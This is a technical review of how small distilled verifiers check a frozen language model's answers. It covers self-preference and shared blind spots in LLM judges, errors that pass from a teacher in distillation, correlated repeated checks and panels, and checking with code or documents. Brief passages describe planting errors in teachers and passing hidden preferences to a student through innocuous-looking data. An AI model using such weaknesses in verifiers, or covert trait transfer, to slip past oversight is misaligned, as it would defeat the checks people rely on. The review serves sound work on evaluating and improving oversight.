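1. Collect questions that the frozen model answered wrongly.
2. Find wrong answers to the same questions from models that are about as accurate as the frozen model but unrelated to it and to the verifier.
3. Have the verifier judge all the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
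4. Have a second verifier, unrelated to the frozen model, judge the same answers.

Using the same questions and similarly accurate models keeps the difficulty roughly equal. The second verifier is needed because the frozen model's errors may simply be more convincing to any reader. The results might look like this:

| | Accepts frozen model's errors | Accepts unrelated model's errors | Difference |
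|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier being tested | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Unrelated verifier | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

Ten of the 20 points appear with both verifiers, so they come from the frozen model's more convincing errors. The other ten suggest that the tested verifier shares some of the frozen model's errors. But with 200 answers behind each percentage, the 95% interval on this excess is about ±14 points, so the excess could be due to chance. With 1,000 answers, the interval is about ±6 points. Comparing the answers question by question usually narrows it.

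Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a similar comparison to recheck earlier findings that models favour their own answers. They had a judge choose between its own wrong answer and a better one. As a baseline, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after they subtracted this baseline. Most of the apparent self-preference came from the judges' uncertainty on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

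The remainder varied between models. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 favoured its own wrong answers 5 points less than other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own by 20 points, though it had only 20 wrong answers to test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, seven of the 11 judges favoured their own wrong answers by a statistically significant margin. The judges always saw a better answer next to the wrong one, which may have helped them notice the error, and a verifier that reads one answer at a time doesn't have that help.

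This kind of comparison can't find an error that nearly every model makes, because the verifier will accept it from the unrelated models too. A developer can look for such errors by having the verifier answer each question before it sees the frozen model's answer. If the verifier gives the same wrong answer and later accepts the frozen model's, the two models share the error. If the verifier answers correctly but still accepts the wrong answer, it either missed the error or the frozen model's argument misled it. When a verifier only outputs scores, the developer can often put the questions to the language model it was trained from instead.

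### Similar models accept each other's errors

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of related and unrelated verifiers, testing 37 models on nine benchmarks that covered logic puzzles, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Verifier gain was largest when the solver and verifier came from different families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3. It was smaller when they came from the same family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. More accurate models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

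These averages don't fully separate shared errors from subtle ones. A strong model checking its own answers sees only a strong model's errors, while many of the errors it sees from other families come from weaker models and are easier to catch. Strong models may also leave few errors for a later self-check to find, because they already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

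In a second analysis, Lu and colleagues measured similarity directly by converting the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then comparing each pair of models. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Verifier gain fell as similarity rose for pairs from different families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. The family labels are imperfect because the "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, so some pairs counted as unrelated are partly related.

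Two models can have similar wording but make different mistakes, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity from the models' answers to multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If the accuracies are *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> and each question has *k* options, it is

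*a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>) / (*k* − 1).

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. Subtracting chance agreement matters because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. Similarity had a larger effect on judges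 with fewer than 32 billion parameters, which suggests that small verifiers may be more prone to this bias. However, the scores count every answer a judge accepted, right or wrong, so they may partly reflect judges recognising more of a similar model's right answers.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in a larger set of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and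 a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look as if they shared an error.

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but models from different developers can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

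A verifier that solves each question itself and accepts only matching answers will accept a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake as the frozen model. Suppose the verifier is also wrong on 80% of the questions that the frozen model gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the false-accept rate is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, about a third of the time, the rate would be 27%.

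Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A small verifier that works this way would therefore accept the errors it shares with a stronger model and also reject many of that model's right answers.

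### Six medical models and their own errors

The clearest evidence that verifiers accept their own errors comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about medical images. Six open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgments.

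The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and in how easily each model's errors were accepted, as the second verifier does in the test above. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance were from 2.32 times as high (for Lingshu-7B) to 8.53 times as high (for MedGemma-1.5-4B). For a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors, these ratios would mean accepting about 70% and 90% of its own.

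Verifiers could also produce this pattern by favouring their own style in general, so Jin and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The verifiers favoured their own answers in both groups, so part of the effect is general self-preference. But they did so by an average of 7 points more when the answers were wrong (95% interval 2 to 12). The gap was 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B, and two of the six models had gaps in the opposite direction.

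When the models answered 1,503 questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 76% of the time and corrected themselves 8% of the time. This is consistent with a shared blind spot, although Jin and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism.

Newer and larger models show self-preference too. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) covers medical answers from models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, a judge ranked its own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked them, and answer quality didn't account for the difference. These rankings don't measure how many wrong answers a judge would accept.

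These experiments compared a model with itself, with its relatives or with models that happened to give similar answers. Distilling from the frozen model should make a verifier more similar to it, and therefore more likely to accept its errors. This is an inference, because none of the experiments used a distilled verifier. The strength of the effect depends on how errors pass from a teacher to a student.

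### Three routes for inherited errors

A distilled verifier could inherit errors in three ways:

- **Wrong verdicts in the labels.** The teacher marks a wrong answer as right, and the verifier learns to accept answers like it.
- **Faulty habits of argument in the chains.** The teacher reaches the right verdict by a bad method, such as calling a step correct because it looks familiar. The verifier learns the method and later applies it where it fails.
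- **A shared base model.** The verifier starts from the same pretrained model as the frozen model or the teacher, and so has the same gaps before distillation begins.

Filtering against known answers removes bad arguments that lead to wrong verdicts but keeps any that reach the right verdict. It also does not address blind spots that come from the base model.

Even when the filter works, it only prevents the verifier from learning to accept wrong answers. Suppose the frozen model is also the teacher. It judges 1,000 of its own answers, of which 200 are wrong, and accepts 140 of the wrong ones. Without a filter, those 140 enter the training data labelled as right. The filter removes them, but the 60 wrong answers that remain all contain errors the teacher can already catch. The verifier sees no examples of the teacher's blind spots and has to rely on its base model's existing ability to catch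 those errors. Training on bare labels from the answer key, as DRR does, keeps all 200 wrong answers.

### Evidence on wrong verdicts

Seo and Lim's experiment showed that students copy wrong labels. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) explains mathematically why this kind of copying happens when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a wrong class a substantial probability, the training loss pulls the student towards that class. The paper finds that distillation from an imperfect teacher passes on errors disproportionately, though not in every case. It studies neural networks in general, not verifiers.

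To measure inheritance cleanly, an experiment should change only the teacher. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) did this by distilling six teachers into five kinds of small student, with the same distillation settings for every pair. The models classify jets, the sprays of particles from a particle collision, by whether a top quark produced them. Each student learned from both its teacher's probabilities and the true labels.

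All 30 students had a higher AUC than the same student trained without a teacher, and the improvement grew with the teacher's strength. The number of background jets rejected for each one wrongly let through rose by an average of 9% with the weakest teacher and 40% with the strongest. The students also copied mistakes that only their own teacher made. Distillation can therefore make a model more accurate overall while passing on particular errors, so a rise in a verifier's accuracy doesn't rule out new blind spots.

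None of the main verifier studies varies only the teacher. ThinkPRM, GenRM and Mid-Harness each used one teacher in their main tests, and DRR's verifier did not learn from a teacher's reasoning. A suitable experiment would train two verifiers from the same base model, on the same questions and answers, with the same filter and the same number of reasoning chains. One would learn from the frozen model's reasoning, and the other from the reasoning of an unrelated model that is equally good at checking. Equal ability matters because a stronger teacher would probably help regardless of its other properties, as the physics results show. If the verifier taught by the frozen model accepted more of that model's errors than the other verifier did, but no more of other models' errors, that would be good evidence that it had inherited the frozen model's blind spots.

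Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, and found larger improvements when the two models were less similar. They suggest that a different model can supply knowledge that the student lacks. The same may be true of a verifier's teacher, but the student in these experiments was the stronger model, and in distillation it is usually the weaker one.

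### Evidence on faulty habits

*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) planted a known error in teachers and measured how often students picked it up. The task was close to a verifier's work, since the model scored eight items, such as products returned for a shopping search, and listed the scores. The researchers trained each teacher to end the list one item early about 20% of the time, an error the students almost never made on their own.

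Students trained to imitate the teacher's text, as most distilled verifiers are, made the error about as often as the teacher did. This held in four model families, with students of 0.8 to 7 billion parameters.

The outcome was different for *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own outputs and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. The method comes in two forms, forward-KL and reverse-KL, which differ in how they measure the gap between the two models. Let *p* be the student's probability of making the error at a given point and *q* the teacher's. To a first approximation, the push towards the error is proportional to

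- *q* − *p* for forward-KL distillation, and
- *p*(1 − *p*)(logit *q* − logit *p*) for reverse-KL distillation, where logit *p* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If *q* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.0007, the forward-KL push is about 50 times larger than the reverse-KL push. Within 42 training steps, forward-KL distillation raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points, while reverse-KL distillation raised it by less than 0.05 points. The formulas predict which form spreads the error, but not how fast the error spreads.

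Reverse-KL distillation often only delayed the error. With five times as much training, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired it. Reverse-KL also failed to protect students that already made the error occasionally. A Qwen3 student that made it in about one output in 900 reached at least half of the teacher's rate within 42 steps. A verifier that shares a base model with its teacher is more likely to start out making some of the same errors occasionally, so the shared base and distillation may reinforce each other. This is an inference, since *ErrOPD* covers formatting and database-query errors, not wrong verdicts.

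The inherited error was also easy to miss in testing. The teacher made it in only a fifth of its outputs, so it didn't appear when Qwen3 students always chose their most probable next token. A developer who samples several verification chains in use should also sample several in testing.

Filtering out a teacher's incorrect solutions can keep a student model from learning habits that prevent a correct final answer. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter student model to solve geometry problems with diagrams. The 8-billion-parameter teacher failed to finish 22% of its solutions within the length limit. After training on 900 problems, students that imitated only the teacher's correct solutions finished 76% of test problems. Students trained by on-policy distillation, which has no such filter, finished 63% and were 7.9 points less accurate.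 When the researchers applied on-policy distillation to the students trained on filtered solutions, the share of finished problems fell from 76% to 62%.

The answer-key filter automatically removed unfinished solutions because they had no correct answer. A careless verification chain often reaches the right verdict and passes the filter, so this kind of filter probably protects a verifier from bad habits less well than it protected these solvers.

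Distillation can also pass on style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. Their leakage score is based on the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above it. The final score is the average of this percentage over the two students. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini with students based on Mistral-7B, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

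The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell as the judges became less closely related to the models that wrote the training data:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

The bias was almost as strong when one student taught the next. The judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the bias score for GPT-like and Gemini-like pairs from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the bias came from surface features.

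*Preference Leakage* tests only judges that assess their own descendants, although it defines the relationship in both directions. A distilled verifier is itself the descendant, and if the frozen model is its teacher, it judges its teacher's answers. The leakage was also weakest on mathematical and other questions with a definite answer, which verifiers usually check. So a verifier may be biased towards its teacher's style, but these experiments don't show that it would accept more wrong answers.

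Leakage also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers instead of imitating its text. This is a modest argument for training a verifier on bare verdicts or preferences when the frozen model is the teacher.

### Evidence on the shared base model

Training a verifier doesn't erase everything its base model learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares ten leading reward models and finds that those built on Llama consistently favour different human values from those built on Gemma. The differences persisted in new reward models trained on different base models, with the source and amount of data controlled. This is direct evidence that a reward model keeps some of its base model's value biases. It doesn't show whether a verifier also keeps its base model's mistakes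 in reasoning, though it probably keeps some.

A model can pass traits to a related model through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who prompted a teacher model to act obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the same idea to plant hidden preferences. Its teacher is the student's base model with a biased prompt, and the student completes digit sequences while learning from the teacher's probabilities.

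If a blind spot could spread in this way, filtering answers would not stop it, because the training data would contain nothing visibly wrong. However, these experiments transferred preferences deliberately given to the teacher, not errors in checking. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only added weights. If that is right, the risk depends partly on how a developer trains the verifier. Mid-Harness's distilled verifier is worth examining for this effect because it was a LoRA-trained copy of the agent it checked, although its teacher was a different model.

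### Learning from labelled failures

Training the verifier on the frozen model's labelled failures could address all these worries by removing shared blind spots, since the verifier can learn precisely where that model goes wrong. Suppose the frozen model often adds 20% to undo a 20% discount. Each of these answers will be labelled wrong because it doesn't match the answer key. After enough examples, the verifier may reject the pattern even if its base model used to make the same mistake.

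The argument depends on the labels being right. It supports training on the frozen model's answers when they are labeled using an answer key, but not on the frozen model's own verdicts or reasoning chains. A developer could train the verifier on the frozen model's attempts, paired with checks written by an unrelated model.

Existing results partly support the reply. Singh and colleagues' judges became better at judging stronger models' answers after training on such answers, and *SAFE* found that adding a model's specific errors helped its verifier. But neither result shows that the judges or the verifier overcame errors they would have made themselves. They might have become better at catching errors in general, or learned which kinds of question models tend to get wrong.

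Mid-Harness hints that what the verifiers learned is not very specific to one model. Kang and colleagues trained the verifiers for the 4-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter agents on comparisons from the 9-billion-parameter agent's attempts, and distillation helped the other two agents at least as much as it helped that one. If the verifiers had mainly learned to spot mistakes peculiar to the 9-billion-parameter agent, that agent should have benefited most. However, the differences are within the noise, and the three agents belong to one family and may fail in similar ways.

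A direct test would be to train one verifier on the frozen model's failures and another on an equal number of failures from an unrelated model, then compare their false-accept rates on both models' errors. The most useful questions would be those that the frozen model and the verifier's base model get wrong in the same way. If the verifier trained on the frozen model's failures had a lower false-accept rate on those questions than the other verifier, the training would have reduced a shared blind spot.

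Rare errors would remain a problem. Among 1,000 collected errors, a type of mistake that accounts for 2% of them appears only 20 times. That may be too few for the verifier to learn the pattern, and the test set will probably contain even fewer.

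## Giving the verifier independent evidence

Running a verifier twice catches fewer errors than two independent checks would if both runs tend to accept the same wrong answers. If a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and the two checks are independent, only 9% should pass both. But suppose that 25 of 100 wrong answers are hard for the verifier, which accepts each of them 90% of the time, and that the other 75 are easy, with a 10% chance of acceptance. On average, 30 of the 100 pass one check and 21 pass two, about 20 of which are hard. About 15 still pass after five checks. The first check removes most of the easy errors, leaving mostly hard ones that the verifier will usually accept again.

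### What repeated checks add

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turned this effect into a formula. Let α be the chance that the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer in one check. It varies from error to error, and its average is the false-accept rate *f*. If the system returns an answer only when all *k* checks accept it, the share of wrong answers that get through is the average of α<sup>k</sup>, written *m*<sub>k</sub>. If the frozen model's accuracy is *a* and the verifier never rejects a right answer, then

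share of returned answers that are right = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*<sub>k</sub>).

In the example above, *m*<sub>2</sub> is 0.21, while independence would make it 0.09. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer measures how far a verifier is from independence:

ρ = (*m*<sub>2</sub> − *f*²) / (*f*(1 − *f*)).

The correlation is 0 if every error has the same chance of acceptance, and 1 if the verifier always accepts some errors and never accepts the others. In the example it is 0.57. Han's main table uses a lower correlation of 0.3, with a frozen model that is right half the time and a false-accept rate of 30%.

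| Number of checks | Wrong answers among those returned, if checks were independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Five checks leave about 20 times as many failures as they would if the checks were independent. True blind spots are worse because they limit accuracy however many checks are run. If the verifier always accepts a share *s* of the errors, the accuracy of returned answers cannot exceed *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*), where *a* is the model's own accuracy. With *a* at 50% and *s* at 10%, the limit is 91%.

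Han tested the method only on simulated data, so the table illustrates the mechanism and doesn't describe any real verifier. The formula also treats all the checks as alike, which suits repeated runs of one verifier but not a mixture of different ones.

A developer can measure ρ by running the verifier twice on each of the frozen model's wrong answers and counting how many it accepts both times. In one of Han's simulations, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.27 when the true value was 0.30. The ceiling is much harder to measure. With five verdicts per error, the simulated results looked nearly the same whether the verifier accepted a tenth of the errors every time or only 97% of the time, and it took 50 verdicts to tell the two cases apart. If the verifier always picks its most probable next token, it should give the same verdict every time, so repeating the check is pointless.

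### When further checks do harm

Real verifiers also reject right answers, and they are much more likely to reject some kinds, such as correct but unusual code, than others. If an answer must pass every check, each extra check removes more right answers. Another check helps only if the verifier accepts a larger share of the remaining right answers than of the remaining wrong ones.

Han gives an example with the same wrong answers as in the table, but with a verifier that accepts right answers only 67% of the time on average. Of the answers returned, 69.0% are right after one check and 78.7% after five, but the share falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. By then, the remaining wrong answers are ones the verifier almost always accepts, while it accepts few right answers that consistently. Even at the peak of five checks, only about 18% of the right answers pass all five, by Han's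 formula.

Repeating a check is worth paying for when the verifier's errors are random, which a low ρ indicates. When ρ is high, Han recommends spending the money on a check that fails in different ways, by changing the model family or the source of evidence.

### Panels of verifiers

Since similar models tend to accept each other's errors, a panel drawn from several model families ought to be more independent than one verifier run several times. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much more. Nine large models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All of them followed a prompt, with no training as verifiers. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

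effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to the better judges hardly helped. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because the "right" label was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes on RewardBench's paired responses.

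Panels can help even when their judges make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online shopping data, reports that a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet still outperformed each individual judge. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

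*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter judges, both trained from Qwen2.5 with the same reinforcement learning but different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel was worth about a tenth of a vote. Training the same verifier twice therefore adds little independent evidence, although it doubles the compute needed for training and running it. The paper also found that using judges from different model families did not consistently make their errors more independent, so a developer should measure the correlation on the frozen model's own errors before adding another verifier.

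An average correlation can also make a useful check hard to recognize. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studies adding a signal that doesn't come from a language model, and argues that the signal may be useful mainly on a small set of questions. Its vote matters most when the panel is nearly tied, and an average over all questions barely reflects this.

### A reviewer from another developer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with a review by a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. None had special training for the task. Each of the ten set-ups had 90 reviews, and a program matched the reviewers'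 findings to the planted errors.

The table shows what reviewers found when they started a new session and saw only the finished text. The last row leaves out one text on which a GPT-5.4 review failed.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude once | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 once | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
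| Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 of 150 (58.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude reviews (95% interval 7 to 22 points). Much of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since one GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews. Of the 145 errors in the last row, the mixed pair found 82, six more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models also missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96 errors, not 85.

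The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, matter most for small verifiers. Song's F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0 when it saw the original request and 27.0 when it didn't, while Claude scored 28.6 in a new session. A reviewer from another family is of little use if it is too weak to find the errors. About 9% of the other models' false alarms also seemed to come from gaps in their own training, and most of those were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist.

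**Restricting what the reviewer sees** takes almost no extra work and addresses a different weakness, which is that a reviewer that has read the conversation behind an answer may be persuaded to accept it. The evidence that restriction helps is thin. Claude's F1 was 27.1 when it reviewed its work in the original conversation and 28.6 in a new session, a difference within the noise. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation scored lower than either, at 21.7. Hiding the original request changed the scores of the three other models by −0.2, +2.2 and +3.0 points, but Song did not test whether these changes were significant. A verifier already works outside the frozen model's conversation, so a developer could restrict it further only by hiding the frozen model's rationale. The rationale could then no longer persuade the verifier, but the verifier would also lose the steps in which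 an error might be visible.

Song's study has several weaknesses. The errors were planted, nobody checked the matching program by hand, and the records of Claude's reviews can't be compared with its raw output. The table also comes from the first of three runs, which was Claude's best. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. When Song repeated the comparison on older models' published outputs from another benchmark, the mixed pair was ahead by only 0.5 points, which is well within the noise. The study matched the number of reviews but not their cost. Overall, it modestly supports using a capable second model, but it doesn't support using a weak one just because it is different.

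### Letting a program do the calculation

Running code can give a verifier evidence that doesn't depend on any model's memory. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to check sums of three to ten three-digit numbers. Half of the stated totals were wrong, by up to 5%. The smaller model got much worse as the sums grew longer, while the larger one performed about the same. When the smaller model wrote a short program and a computer ran it, most of the decline disappeared.

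T1 builds this into a verifier with two stages:

1. The small model reads the question and the proposed solution and writes a Python program that tests the answer. A computer runs four such programs, and the system discards the answer unless at least one of them confirms it.
2. A distilled verifier scores the answers that remain.

GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, taught the students to write programs and verification chains. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was the teacher for a version of the second stage that only scores steps. The students had 0.36, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and each checked 64 solutions per problem, written by a model of its own size. T1 therefore doesn't test a small verifier on a larger model, though it shows what distillation failed to teach very small verifiers.

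| Method of choosing an answer (1-billion-parameter Llama) | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45.8% |
| Distilled reasoning verifier | 45.4% |
| The same, with a second pass | 46.0% |
| The same, with code in place of the second pass | 50.6% |

The distilled verifier did no better than a vote. A second pass without tools added 0.6 points, much as Han's theory would suggest, while code added 5.2 points. On GSM8K, code raised the 0.36-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.4% to 39.9%. On MATH-500, a 1-billion-parameter verifier with code also beat an 8-billion-parameter distilled verifier without code.

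One problem shows where the gain comes from. A solution contained the error 37 × 2 = 374. The distilled verifier checked the solution line by line and marked every step correct. The program solved the equation, got a different answer and rejected the solution.

The study's figures for individual verdicts imply that, with code, the false-accept rate fell from about 18% to 8%, while the false-reject rate rose from 22% to 26%. Some of the new rejections came from faulty programs. One program failed to recognise that two forms of the same expression were equal, so it rejected a correct answer. The second stage can't recover an answer rejected this way.

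Checking with code also adds fairly little computation. The programs took about 611 tokens per solution, compared with 4,431 for the distilled verifier's eight written checks, so they increased the tokens used for checking by about 14%. The relative increase is larger for a scoring verifier, which writes no text. A tenth of the training examples was enough to teach the model to write programs with competitive results. The developer also needs a secure place to run model-written code.

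Most of the accuracy gain came from the code check. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.4% with a step-by-step scoring verifier, 52.4% with code alone, and 53.2% with both. If a program can test the answer, a developer should build that test before spending money on distilled reasoning, then measure how much the reasoning adds.

Code helps mainly with errors of calculation, not errors of understanding. In T1's tests it helped with algebra and number theory but not with geometry or the hardest problems. If the verifier misreads a question, its program will repeat the mistake. In the earlier shirt example, a program that adds 20% to the $40 sale price will confirm the wrong original price of $48. A program that instead takes 20% off $48 gets $38.40, which doesn't match the sale price. Where possible, the program should test the proposed answer against the conditions in the question instead of solving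 the problem again in the same way.

### Checking against a document

A small verifier needs an outside source when it lacks the knowledge to check an answer. In T1's tests on health, economics and history questions, a search program fetched three Wikipedia summaries for each question, and the verifier looked for statements that contradicted them. This helped overall, but the results were unstable because the search often returned poor material. The results improved considerably when GPT-4o wrote a suitable document for each question.

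A small model can compare a claim with a document much more easily than it can remember the facts. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a checker with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. The checker was trained on examples generated by GPT-4, including realistic factual errors. The paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported by a text.

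Newer checkers have improved little on this. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) distilled GPT-4o mini's written reasoning into a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, after discarding the chains whose verdict disagreed with the human label. The model's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 78.1, compared with 77.4 for a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average on the benchmark's leaderboard by November 2026 was 79.5, from a model with 27 billion parameters. The 95% interval for the GauntletScore system's own score is about two points wide, so these gaps mean little. A very small model can evidently check claims about as well as a much larger one, at least on this benchmark.

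It is less clear that the distilled reasoning was responsible. When Rao and colleagues trained the same model to give only a verdict, it scored 57.5, more than 20 points lower, but that comparison probably exaggerates the value of reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck does almost as well as ThinknCheck without writing an explanation. The verdict-only model also scored 21.7 on scientific claims, far below the 50 expected from guessing, which suggests that something went wrong in its training or output.

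In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) distilled both direct verdicts and written reasoning from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 into an 8-billion-parameter version called ClearCheck, which scored about the same either way. Changing the training examples did help. Small checkers do poorly on claims that require combining several facts, so the researchers built more of them. A language model took a fact from one document, asked a question about it, answered the question from a second document, and repeated the process to link more facts. To make unsupported claims, the researchers removed some of the documents or altered a detail.

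| Model (F1) | CoverBench (complex claims) | HoVer (several steps) | All 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 59.3 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| ClearCheck without the new examples, 8 billion | 58.5 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| ClearCheck, 8 billion | 66.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| OpenAI's o1, prompted with nine examples | 75.1 | 85.3 | 88.7 |

The new examples closed about half of the gap to o1 on multi-step claims, and somewhat less on the complex ones.

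Seo and colleagues also found that the tests were unreliable. Of 1,749 examples, 117 (6.7%) had a wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models. The percentages don't apply to the full datasets, because the researchers had filtered and rebalanced the examples. But an error rate of that size is larger than most differences between leading checkers.

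Small checkers still struggle with arithmetic and unfamiliar material. On claims that required a calculation from the document, ThinknCheck was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and training on scientific and arithmetic examples raised this only to 61%. To check such claims, a verifier needs code as well as a document. For unfamiliar material, training on similar examples can help. In *FISCAL* (2025), training the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on artificial financial claims raised its F1 on a financial test from 53.1 to 60.7.

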